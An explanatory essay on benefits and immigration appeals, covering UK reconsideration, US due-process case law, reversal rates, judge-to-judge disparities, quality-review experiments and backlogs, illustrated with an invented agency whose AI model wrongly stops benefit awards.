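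Until 2013, a claimant who disagreed with a UK benefits decision could appeal straight to an independent tribunal. That year, the Department for Work and Pensions introduced mandatory reconsideration, which requires claimants to ask the department to look at the decision again before they can appeal. The reform had a sensible purpose, since a quick internal correction is better for everyone than months waiting for a hearing.

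Appeals fell from roughly half a million in 2012–13 to just over 100,000 in 2014–15. Reconsideration can't explain the whole drop, because in early 2014 the department also paused most repeat medical assessments for its main out-of-work sickness benefit, and those assessments had led to many appeals. We also can't tell from the fall in appeals whether the department was correcting its mistakes earlier or wearing people out.

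The outcomes for people who continue give some reason to suspect the second. Where officials had reviewed an existing PIP award after an assessment between April 2020 and March 2025, 35% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. In 48% of those appeals, the department, which had already looked at the case twice, changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. New evidence may explain some of the changes, but claimants who stopped after the reconsideration did not have their cases looked at a third time.

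Tribunals also decide most social security appeals in the claimant's favour. *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025* reports that 58% of those decided at a hearing succeeded. The figure for January to March 2026 was 60%, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*, which also reports that PIP made up 61% of new appeals. Yet tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of initial PIP decisions and 1% of decisions on award reviews. The 60% is a share of appeals heard and the 3% is a share of all initial PIP decisions, so both are accurate, but neither is the department's error rate.

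The wait for an appeal is now about eight months and may get longer. *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* records 55% more new social security appeals than a year earlier, while the tribunal dealt with only 9% more.

### Getting more people to appeal

A clearer letter is the cheapest remedy. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority to write to 35,050 people who had ignored an earlier notice about a tax credit. About 14% of those who got a notice much like the first one claimed the money, compared with 23% of those who got a simpler version. Most of the good experiments concern first-time benefit claims, which are easier than disputing a decision, so their results may not carry over fully to appeals.

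But *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) found no effect on claims from letters and text messages about the same credit sent to more than a million Californian households. A likely reason is that these people had to file a tax return, while those in the earlier experiment had already filed and only had to send back a short form. This suggests that the invented agency should print the appeal form on the back of the letter, with the claimant's details already filled in.

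Offering people help with a claim works better than only telling them they can make one, though most may still not claim. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably entitled to food assistance but weren't receiving it. After nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those told about the programme and 18% of those also offered help with the application by telephone.

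In-person help matters too, at least for disability claims. Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) found that when the US Social Security Administration closed a local office, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%.

The evidence on whether representation helps is more mixed. In a study of British tribunals, Genn and Genn (1989) estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%. But representatives may choose stronger cases, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) avoided this problem by randomly offering free representation to people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. The offer had no clear effect on whether they won, and it delayed their cases. Some people who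 weren't offered representation found help elsewhere, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

These studies compare people who had already appealed. In the invented case, where 9,000 people know about their right and don't use it, advisers could easily make more difference by persuading people to appeal than by helping those who already have. Many claimants have no adviser. Law Centre NI (2026) lists 74 appeal outcomes, including adjournments, for attendance allowance (a benefit for disabled people over pension age) in Northern Ireland in 2025–26. The claimant had no representative in 60 of them.

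Continuing payments during an appeal helps people who can't afford to wait for a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Americans whose disability benefits are ending on medical grounds can also keep them during an appeal, but they normally have to ask within ten days of receiving the notice and may have to repay the money if they lose. The risk of that debt could deter the people who most need the income.

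Some claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a British sickness benefit, could get payments while they waited for a tribunal but not during the compulsory reconsideration that came first. In the *Connor* case (2020), the High Court ruled that requiring these claimants to go through reconsideration first was a disproportionate obstacle to reaching the tribunal. Experimental evidence on how continued payment affects the number of appeals is more limited than the evidence on letters and telephone help. But continued payment clearly reduces the harm from delay and gives the agency a reason to decide quickly.

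The remaining option is to review decisions without waiting for people to ask. Medicare Advantage does this at the second stage of an appeal, where an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no such rule. KFF notes a suggestion from the inspector general that insurers may examine appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will check them, which could help explain why Medicare Advantage has the highest reversal rate, though the programmes differ in many other ways. Patients still have to make the first appeal themselves, and nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials are never appealed.

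Automatic payment removes that step as well. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimated in 2017 that phone and broadband customers got compensation for only about one in seven delayed repairs, late installations and missed appointments. Since 2019, the main providers have paid fixed sums for these failures without waiting for a claim. Automatic payment works here because a provider can easily tell when an engineer didn't turn up. An agency can pay automatically only if it can tell which decisions its model got wrong.

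### Whether easier appeals attract weak ones

The usual objection is that the effort of appealing screens out weak claims. On this view, people with strong cases will put up with a long form that people with weak ones won't bother to fill in. An easy process, especially one where AI writes the appeal, will therefore bury the good claims under bad ones.

The evidence is divided on whether the effort of applying screens out people with less need. In Pennsylvania it did, because the people who enrolled after receiving letters and telephone help were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than those who enrolled unprompted, though they were still entitled to the money. The American office closures had the opposite effect. Applications fell by only 10% while the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The losses were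 greatest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions, and a long form seems to select partly for people who are good at filling in forms.

Weak appeals do cost money. Suppose the 80,000 people whose benefits the agency rightly stopped appeal at the same 5% rate as the 20,000 it wronged. The agency then gets 5,000 appeals, 4,000 of them weak. If each appeal takes three hours to review, reviewers spend 15,000 hours restoring 600 awards, or 25 hours per award. They will also restore some awards by mistake. If a simpler form doubles both kinds of appeal, the agency needs twice as many reviewers, but each correction still takes 25 hours. The cost per correction rises only if the new appeals are weaker than the old ones.

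Reopening all 100,000 stopped awards would also take 25 hours per correction if reviewers corrected 60% of the errors. But if all the errors are among, say, 25,000 people with irregular wages, the agency can reopen only those files, without anyone having to fill in a form. That would take 75,000 hours and restore 12,000 awards, at a little over six hours each.

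## Accuracy and consistency when thousands of cases are decided

The cost estimates for reopening files assumed that reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they look at. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and few agencies know their own. Much of the evidence on how accurately and consistently people decide claims in bulk comes from American officials and judges who handle disability, asylum and veterans' cases. Their mistakes differ from a model's, but an agency that corrects a model's mistakes by hand will depend on people working under similar conditions.

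### From a first refusal to a federal court

Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back and applies for US Social Security disability benefits. She has to show that a medical condition prevents her from doing any substantial paid work. A state agency makes the first decision for the federal Social Security Administration (SSA), relying mainly on her medical records. If it refuses her, she can ask it to reconsider the whole claim. If it refuses again, she can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA employee who decides independently of the officials who turned her down.

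Nobody argues against a claimant at a Social Security Administration (SSA) disability hearing, because the SSA doesn't send a lawyer. The judge therefore has to look for the weaknesses in her case as well as the strengths. If she loses, she can ask the SSA's Appeals Council to review the decision, though the council may decline. After that, she can sue in federal court. The court mostly checks whether the SSA followed the law and had enough evidence, rather than deciding for itself whether she can work.

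A very large number of people now take disability claims through nearly the same route that the US Supreme Court described in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that the Social Security Administration's administrative law judges decided 629,337 disability claims in 2013, or nearly 540 per judge. At 2,000 working hours a year, that leaves a judge less than four hours per claim to read the file, hold the hearing and reach a decision. Immigration judges resolved matters for an average of more than 1,000 people each that year.

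### How much procedure is worth paying for

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and since 1970 the courts have treated benefits that someone already receives as a kind of property. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, decided that year, gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before their payments stop. The case began in New York City, where officials had offered a full hearing only after stopping them.

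The Supreme Court also required that recipients get notice of the reasons for the decision. At the hearing, they can give evidence in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the state doesn't have to provide one. The person deciding must be impartial, must not have helped to make the original decision, and must explain the outcome and the evidence for it. The Court thought the expense of these hearings justified because people on welfare have nothing to live on while they wait, a situation it described using the trial court's phrase "brutal need".

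George Eldridge asked for the same protection for disability benefits, which he had received since 1968. In March 1972 he told the state agency in a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, wrote that it had provisionally found him no longer disabled, and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough. His payments ended after July. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing, but he sued, arguing that the hearing should have come before the payments stopped.

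Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The majority reasoned that a disabled worker probably needs the money less urgently than someone on welfare, since disability insurance isn't limited to the poor, and that he gets back pay if he wins later. It also reasoned that disability decisions depend mainly on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper, and that Eldridge had been able to see the evidence and answer it in writing. Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, dissented. He pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

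*Mathews* is still the general test for how much procedure the Constitution requires. The Court weighs three things: what the person stands to lose, how far an extra procedure would reduce the risk of losing it by mistake, and what the procedure would cost the government. The justices did not write a formula, but lawyers and economists often read the test as one. Add the procedure if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

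where *p*₀ is the chance of a wrong decision without the procedure, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is the cost of a wrong decision and *C* is the cost of the procedure in each case.

Suppose a claimant stands to lose $5,000 and a hearing costs $800. The hearing breaks even if it lowers the chance of error by 16 percentage points, because 0.16 × $5,000 = $800. The test therefore justifies a hearing that lowers the chance of error by 30 points, which is worth $1,500, but not one that lowers it by 10 points, which is worth $500.

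The invented agency stopped 100,000 awards and got 20,000 of them wrong, so hearings for everybody can't lower its 20% error rate by 30 points. They would cost $80 million and, with a more realistic fall of 10 points, prevent $50 million of losses. But if all the errors are among 25,000 people with irregular wages, then 80% of the decisions in that group were wrong and a 30-point fall is quite possible. Hearings for those 25,000 would cost $20 million and prevent $37.5 million of losses. An agency that knows which group its errors are concentrated in can therefore justify hearings for that group, even when hearings for everyone would cost more than they save.

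### Mashaw's objections

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who had studied disability adjudication, criticised the decision in the year it came out. He wrote that the test "conceives of the values of procedure too narrowly". The test gives no value to a hearing that doesn't change the outcome, but a claimant may still want to tell her story to the person deciding her case, and may feel the government has treated her with contempt if nobody listens.

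One could add a term for dignity to the left-hand side. In the 10-point example, any value over $300 would justify the hearing. But nobody knows how to measure the value of dignity, so a judge who liked hearings could always choose a large enough figure. The Court's argument for counting costs is also serious. Money spent on hearings for people who turn out not to qualify may come out of the benefits of people who do.

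Mashaw's other complaint was that the test requires knowledge nobody has. An agency knows how many appeals it loses, but not *p*₀, the share of all its decisions that are wrong. The effect of a hearing is even harder to measure, because people who have hearings differ from people who don't. Veterans who choose a hearing at the Board of Veterans' Appeals seem to do better than those who don't. In *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, Hennings, a former judge of that board, attributes this mostly to the kinds of case in which veterans choose hearings. An agency could measure the effect by offering hearings to some claimants at random and comparing the results, but courts deciding constitutional cases rarely have such evidence.

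Even *L*, the harm from a wrong decision, is uncertain. If losing $5,000 in benefits leads to an eviction and the full harm is $10,000, the hearing that lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points is worth $1,000 and passes the test. Brennan's dissent argued in part that the majority had underestimated this harm.

### Agencies and courts that look for their own mistakes

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the SSA's disability programme, Mashaw set out what else people might want from a benefits system. His three models of administrative justice differ in what they count as a good decision.

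Under bureaucratic rationality, officials try to apply the programme's rules correctly at the lowest total cost, including the cost of mistakes and staff. The warehouse worker would deal with trained clerks, standard forms and written criteria. Under professional treatment, the purpose is to help her, so a doctor or rehabilitation specialist would examine her and use clinical judgement to decide what she needs. Under moral judgment, the purpose is to decide fairly what she deserves, so she would get something like a trial. *Goldberg* is close to moral judgment and *Mathews* to bureaucratic rationality. Mashaw thought the SSA mostly followed bureaucratic rationality, and he defended this as a respectable kind of justice if managers took it seriously.

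*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) describes a 1974 article by Mashaw on the "management side of due process". Mashaw argued that hearings and appeals could not make a welfare programme accurate, because they work only for a claimant who is "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful" at presenting facts. Few claimants fit that description. He wanted the agency to take responsibility for finding its own errors by setting standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, auditing its decisions against them, and using training or extra staff to fix recurring problems.

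In 1975, Henry Friendly, a federal judge, asked whether some kinds of mass justice should instead drop the contest between two sides and have the decision-maker investigate the facts.

Marcus and colleagues want to combine hearings, investigation and management, and apply the idea to ordinary American courts. Most civil cases there now pit a bank, landlord or government agency with a lawyer against a person without one. About 70% of debt collection cases end in a default judgment, which the creditor normally wins because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys review these judgments with a checklist before the court enters them. Researchers examined a set of the judgments case by case and found that more than 10% still had legal defects that should have blocked the judgment or substantially reduced the amount. Another 30% had defects serious enough to require the creditor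 to amend or refile.

The legal basis for the proposal is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). A South Carolina court had jailed a father for twelve months over unpaid child support after a hearing at which the judge asked if there was "anything you want to say". The Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to give him a lawyer, but it did have to tell him that his ability to pay was the central issue, collect his financial details on a form or something similar, let him answer questions about them, and explicitly find that he could pay.

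People harmed by AI could benefit greatly from a reviewer who asks the right question. A claimant who doesn't know why a model flagged her may spend her hearing on the wrong subject. A passive reviewer would rule against her, while one who had seen similar files could ask whether her wages vary from month to month. Marcus and colleagues give the example of a tenant with a good defence who doesn't know she has to prove that she told her landlord about the defects in her flat. An active judge would ask her whether she had reported them.

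Marcus and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to both additions. Judges with crowded dockets have little time to investigate, and may rely on rough guesses about which cases deserve a closer look. Management can reduce errors on average while giving nobody a chance to be heard, so Marcus and colleagues insist on keeping the hearing. Their proposal also goes well beyond current law, since no court has yet used *Turner* to impose new duties of this kind on judges or courts outside child support. It is more convincing as a guide to designing an appeals system than as a prediction about constitutional law.

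### What a reversal rate hides

A reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the original decisions were wrong, as the earlier figures on insurance denials showed, or how good the reviewers are. Managers still usually use it to judge whether reviews are accurate, since it is easy to calculate.

Suppose 1,500 of the people who lost their benefits appeal the invented agency's decisions. The agency was wrong to stop benefits in 1,000 of these cases and right in the other 500. The appeals panel reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones.

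| | Appeals | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Rightly stopped | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Total | 1,500 | 650 | 850 |

The panel reverses 650 of 1,500 decisions, or 43%, and reaches the right answer in 1,050, or 70%. The agency had wrongly stopped 20,000 of 100,000 awards, an error rate of 20%. Someone who knew only the reversal rate could not work out the panel's accuracy or the agency's error rate.

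The panel also wrongly rejects more people than it wrongly pays. Only 50 of the 650 people it pays were not entitled to the money, but 400 of the 850 it rejects were entitled to it, so almost half the people who lose their appeals should have won.

A panel that chose 43% of cases at random to reverse would have the same reversal rate, but it would be right less than half the time. The rate can also change because different people appeal, even if the agency and the panel decide cases as they did before. If another 1,500 people whose benefits the agency rightly stopped decide to appeal, the reversal rate falls to 27%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the agency's decisions had improved.

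The parties in *Mathews* had the same difficulty. The SSA's reversal rate was 58.6% if they counted only the reconsidered decisions that people appealed, and 3.3% if they counted all decisions. The Court remarked that bare statistics like these are rarely a satisfactory measure of fairness.

A target for reversals could make decisions worse. If claimants seldom appeal but the agency always challenges payments it thinks too generous, an official can keep her reversal rate down by refusing doubtful claims. Hubert formally models this problem in courts. In the model, trial judges anticipate who will appeal and may give biased judgments as a result, even when all the judges want the same outcomes. The result is theoretical, so it shows that appeals can encourage errors but not how often they do.

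Reviewing a random sample of cases, as the inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials, is a better way to measure accuracy, ideally with reviewers who don't know the original decision. It is expensive, and the reviewers will make mistakes too.

### When the outcome depends on who decides

An easier check is to compare decision-makers with each other. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) did this in *Refugee Roulette* for US asylum claims, at every level from the first interview with an asylum officer to the federal courts of appeals. They concluded that the result depended largely on which official decided the claim.

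Some of their most quoted figures are weaker evidence than they look. Immigration judges in San Francisco granted asylum in 54% of cases between January 2000 and August 2004, while those in Atlanta granted it in 12%. But the two cities may have had different mixes of applicants, as Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* noted when the study came out. People from China, for example, won asylum more often than people from Haiti.

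Comparisons of judges within one court are much stronger if a clerk assigns cases at random. Each judge then gets roughly the same mix of nationalities, lawyers, and honest and dishonest applicants, and the cases are also similar in ways that no researcher has recorded. A judge who would grant 40% of claims in the long run might easily grant 30 to 50 of a particular hundred by chance. But chance can't produce the range that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, reports for New York, where immigration judges granted between 6% and 91% of claims that the court had assigned without regard to their merits.

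If the two judges at the ends of that range had heard the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 85 of them. If each case has a right answer, one of them would have been wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate would be at least 42.5%. This comparison is one of the few ways to learn about accuracy without deciding cases again, although it doesn't show which judge was wrong.

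The judges' backgrounds predicted part of the difference. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%, according to the study's figures, charted in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019). Judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted it more often, and those who had worked for the government less often. Applicants with lawyers were also much more likely to win asylum, though lawyers may have chosen the stronger cases.

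Disability judges vary as widely. Ho cites a 2013 report by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, which found that individual judges granted between 4% and 98% of claims. The judges sat in offices across the country, so local conditions may explain some of the variation, as they may between San Francisco and Atlanta. But only very unusual local conditions would explain rates as extreme as 4% or 98%.

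Later figures on asylum suggest that the problem lasted. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that the chance of winning asylum as a defence against deportation varied by 57 percentage points from one judge to another, even after adjusting for measurable differences between applicants. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, analysed case-by-case court records and reported in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that the judge had come to matter more. TRAC could not establish that pressure to clear the immigration backlog was the reason, though other administrative courts under similar pressure have become less consistent.

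People disagree about how much inconsistency to tolerate. Immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky argued that people have to live with some unequal justice and warned against drastic remedies, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also rejected quotas for judges and recommended more training and a stronger, more independent appeals body. Taylor observed in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* that scholars had found similar disparities in other agencies long before.

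Legomsky's caution makes sense because consistent decisions can still be wrong. An immigration court could remove all its disparities by refusing every claim. Two judges who each grant 40 of the same 100 claims look consistent, but they could disagree on as many as 80 of them. A quota would equalize the judges' grant rates but might not reduce those disagreements.

AI makes the distinction between consistency and accuracy more important. The hypothetical agency's model is consistent, yet it is wrong about 20,000 people. A judge who refuses 94% of claims stands out when compared with her colleagues. But when one faulty model makes all of an agency's decisions, the agency will see nothing odd in its statistics unless people independently decide some of the same cases for comparison.

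### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Mashaw's idea that agencies should audit their own decisions became popular long before anyone tested it properly. The opportunity came at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals against decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs, usually about disability compensation. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a specialised federal court. For many years, about 90 judges decided roughly 50,000 cases a year.

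In 1998 the board set up a quality review programme in which experienced attorneys checked a random sample of at least 5% of the judges' draft decisions for legal errors. When they found one, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The board's official goals for the programme were to measure its own accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court reversed or sent back.

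The programme chose drafts for review at random, which unintentionally created an experiment. Reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average, so any later difference would be the effect of the review. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues obtained data on more than 500,000 cases for *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). David Ames had run the programme.

Veterans appealed reviewed cases as often as unreviewed ones, and the court sent reviewed cases back just as often. A companion statistical paper, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), estimated the effect of review precisely enough to rule out any appreciable benefit.

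The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two goals. For years the board told Congress that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate, but that figure came from the attorneys who were supposed to find the errors, and each error they reported made the board look worse. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes the attorneys' way of counting errors as extremely deferential to the judges.

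Ho and Marcus report in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When the attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court reversed it or sent it back about three-quarters of the time. The judges were deciding 25 to 30 cases a week, many with thousands of pages of evidence. One said of the pressure to sign, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

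The three-quarters figure should be treated with the same caution as any reversal rate. Also, a decision that the court sends back for a better explanation may turn out to be right. The one-sixth figure is better evidence because both groups judged the same decisions.

The reviewers' leniency alone could explain much of the result. If they fault only 5 to 9 drafts in every 100, the average case can't improve much even if judges accept every memo. The experiment may also have missed some benefits. If the programme led to better training for all the judges, unreviewed cases would have improved along with reviewed ones, and comparing the two would not show that improvement. But the court sent back so many of the appealed decisions that any such improvement can't have solved the problem.

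Similar weaknesses remained several years later. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), the GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed board decisions over the previous three financial years, often because the board had not explained its findings properly. The board's reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable". They could send the judge a memo only if a majority of them agreed, and the judge could ignore it. The GAO couldn't verify the board's published accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined, because the board had lost data.

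The board had designed its sample to estimate the yearly accuracy rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in which cases the reviewers picked, not for the much larger error from reviewers overlooking most of what a court would object to. A larger sample wouldn't reduce that error. The GAO also recommended that the board study whether its judges decide consistently, but the board disagreed with the recommendation.

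Ames and colleagues conclude that neither courts nor agency managers can fix accuracy alone. They want to involve courts, managers, and outside groups with a stake in the decisions. For the agency in the running example, this implies that whoever measures the error rate should not be someone a high rate would embarrass.

### Food inspectors who checked each other

Ho also took part in a trial of quality control that worked better, this time in restaurant inspection. Restaurants in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, had complained that their scores depended on which inspector came. In a trial that began in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored each kitchen independently, then compared their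 answers. The group also met every week to discuss the rules that had caused the most disagreement, and the county wrote guidance on them.

The inspectors disagreed in about 60% of these joint visits. This rate measures inconsistency more directly than grant rates do, because both inspectors saw the same case. Inspectors who agreed on the risk often cited different violations for it, so the disagreements weren't only about the facts.

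Even when working alone, inspectors who took part in peer review recorded 17% to 19% more violations than those in the control group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed. Many had expected the process to cause resentment, but Ho reports that inspectors mostly liked it and learned from each other. The county made peer review permanent.

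Recording more violations isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knew how many violations the kitchens actually had. Lenient inspectors may well have been missing real problems, but the trial doesn't prove it. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that substantial differences between inspectors remained. One day a week is also a fifth of an inspector's working time, which an agency with a long queue of appeals would struggle to spare.

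*Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a later trial with more modest results. Peer review of patent applications led examiners to search the scientific literature more thoroughly and to grant fewer applications at the first attempt, but the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than Ho and Ouellette had expected from earlier writing on the subject.

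Several differences could explain why peer review changed the inspectors' work but quality review did not change decisions on veterans' claims. The inspectors scored each kitchen before hearing their partner's view, while the board's attorneys started from a judge's finished draft. The inspectors also spent hours discussing their disagreements, while the judges received a memo. Peer review results were for the inspectors' own use, while quality review results were meant for Congress. The two experiments can't establish which difference mattered most, and inspecting a kitchen is much simpler than deciding a disability claim.

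The county's later experience suggests that the last difference was important. After the county began publishing restaurant grades based on inspection scores, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. But an independent team of inspectors found no matching improvement in how restaurants handled food. Ho and Elias suspect that inspectors had become more lenient because a citation now had public consequences.

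The invented agency could copy the useful part of the trial. If it reopens the 25,000 files of people with irregular wages, it could give 500 of them to two reviewers, who would see neither each other's answers nor the model's. At three hours a file, the second readings would take 1,500 hours, or 2% of the 75,000 hours needed for the whole job. At least one reviewer would be wrong in every case where they disagreed, and they could discuss those cases before most of the files had been reviewed. Somebody else would still need to occasionally check the cases on which they agreed, since two people trained from the same manual can make the same mistake.

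## Backlogs, shortcuts and complaints written by AI

When an agency gives 500 files to a second reader, everyone else waits slightly longer. The delay hardly matters while reviewers have time to spare, but it becomes serious once appeals arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, which a fault in an AI system can cause within a week.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose the invented agency's appeals panel can decide 100 appeals a week and receives 90, so nobody waits long. If the number received then rises to 130 a week, the queue grows by 30 a week and reaches 1,560 after a year. Someone who appeals then waits nearly 16 weeks, although the panel still decides 100 appeals a week.

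A backlog can take longer to clear than to build up. If arrivals fall back to 90 a week, the panel can decide only 10 old cases a week, so it needs 156 weeks, or three years, to clear a backlog that built up in one year. If arrivals stay at 130 a week and the agency hires enough reviewers to decide that many, the backlog stays at 1,560 cases.

An AI fault is worse because the people it wrongs can all appeal at once. If all 20,000 people whose benefits the agency wrongly stopped did so, the last of them would wait 200 weeks, or almost four years. The usual 90 new appeals a week would join the queue behind them. The panel can decide only 10 more than that each week, so it would need about 38 years to clear the queue.

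Agencies seldom face this because so few people appeal. At the 5% rate assumed earlier, the 100,000 people whose benefits stopped would file 5,000 appeals, and the last person would wait 50 weeks. The low appeal rate has protected agencies from the full consequences of their mistakes, but more people may appeal if AI writes the appeals for them.

Delay does harm even when the final decision is right. If a claimant wins after four years, her back pay doesn't restore the flat she lost in the first year. Delay also makes the right decision harder to reach. Witnesses forget, doctors retire, and the supplier may have replaced the model that made the original decision.

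Managers who rush cases to shorten the queue can lower accuracy further. ABC News' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes the US government packing immigration courtrooms and giving people less notice of their hearings. Less notice leaves people less time to find a lawyer or gather evidence.

A long queue may attract weak appeals against deportation, because an appeal usually suspends deportation and a longer wait lets a person with a hopeless case stay longer. It may also discourage strong appeals from people whose benefits have stopped, since they gain nothing by waiting.

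### Where the queues stand

*Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog* (Soto, 2026) reports, based on official figures, that 3,300,793 cases were pending in the US immigration courts on 22 October 2026. TRAC, which counts active cases, put the number at 3,092,988 at the end of August.

This backlog is shrinking. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the part of the Justice Department that runs the courts, completed nearly 974,000 cases in the financial year to September 2026, the most in its history. EOIR (2026) also reports that it hired more than 300 permanent judges that year and has cut the backlog by more than 678,000 cases since January 2025. A rule from August 2025 made more people eligible to serve as temporary judges, according to *EOIR Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). A fall in new cases also helped, and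 in the first eleven months of the year the courts received 514,061 cases and closed 899,741.

Yet the average wait for pending cases rose from 571 days in July 2024 to 940 days in July 2026. When few new cases come in, the ones left are older on average, so the average wait can rise while the queue gets shorter. This average is therefore a poor guide to how long a new case will take.

The Social Security disability queue has also shrunk. At the start of 2017, more than 1.1 million people were waiting for a hearing, and decisions that year took about 600 days on average. By autumn 2024, fewer than 300,000 people were waiting, and the average had fallen to about 340 days. The Social Security Administration had hired more judges, but a long fall in applications also helped. In 2025 the agency set out to cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000, which could slow cases at every stage.

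In Britain, about 51,000 asylum appeals were waiting to be decided at the end of March 2025, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and a typical appeal took about a year. The Home Office had been clearing a separate backlog of first decisions, and many of the people it refused then appealed. In August 2025, the government announced plans for a new appeals body staffed by independent adjudicators. A faster appeals body will help the people already waiting, but the body will have to keep correcting first decisions if they are poor.

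### The 2002 shortcut at the Board of Immigration Appeals

The United States had already tried to clear an immigration backlog by simplifying appeals. The Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the Justice Department, reviews immigration judges' decisions, mostly on paper. It received fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998. In 1999 the department limited the use of three-member panels and let a single member uphold some decisions without giving reasons. EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) credits this change with a 50% rise in the Board's productivity in 2001.

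The backlog still peaked at more than 56,000 cases in February 2002. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Issues Final Rule Reforming Board of Immigration Appeals Procedures* (2002) reports that 10,000 cases had been pending for three years or more. Attorney General John Ashcroft's reform that year made the shortcut compulsory, requiring a single member to uphold a decision without an opinion if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the case raised no new or substantial question. Ashcroft also cut the Board from 23 positions to 11.

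Decisions became very fast. On 31 October 2002, one Board member signed more than 50. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* calculated this as nearly one every ten minutes over a nine-hour day without a break. By late 2004, the Board's backlog had fallen to roughly 33,000.

But many more people who lost at the Board went on to the federal courts of appeals. Petitions against Board decisions rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2001 to about 12,000 in 2005. Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin (2005), in *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions*, found that the Board was issuing more decisions and that people were challenging a larger share of them, roughly 25% instead of 5%, and attributed the increase to these changes.

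The second change mattered much more. In round numbers, if the Board issues 30,000 decisions a year and people challenge 5% of them, the courts get 1,500 petitions. If the Board issues 45,000 and people still challenge 5%, the courts get 2,250. If people challenge 25% of those 45,000, the courts get 11,250.

Someone who receives a decision without reasons can't tell whether anybody considered her arguments, which is a good reason to ask a court to review it. Someone with no real argument might also petition, to postpone deportation. Both motives probably contributed to the surge, but the totals don't show how much of it came from each.

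Some federal judges thought the Board was missing serious errors. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), the court of appeals in Chicago noted that over the previous year it had reversed the Board at least in part in 40% of 136 petitions. The Department of Justice answered in a 2006 fact sheet that federal courts use similar summary procedures themselves and never see the cases that immigrants win at the Board. The second point is correct, so the 40% can't be used as the Board's error rate. It still shows that the Board had let many mistakes through in the cases that reached this court.

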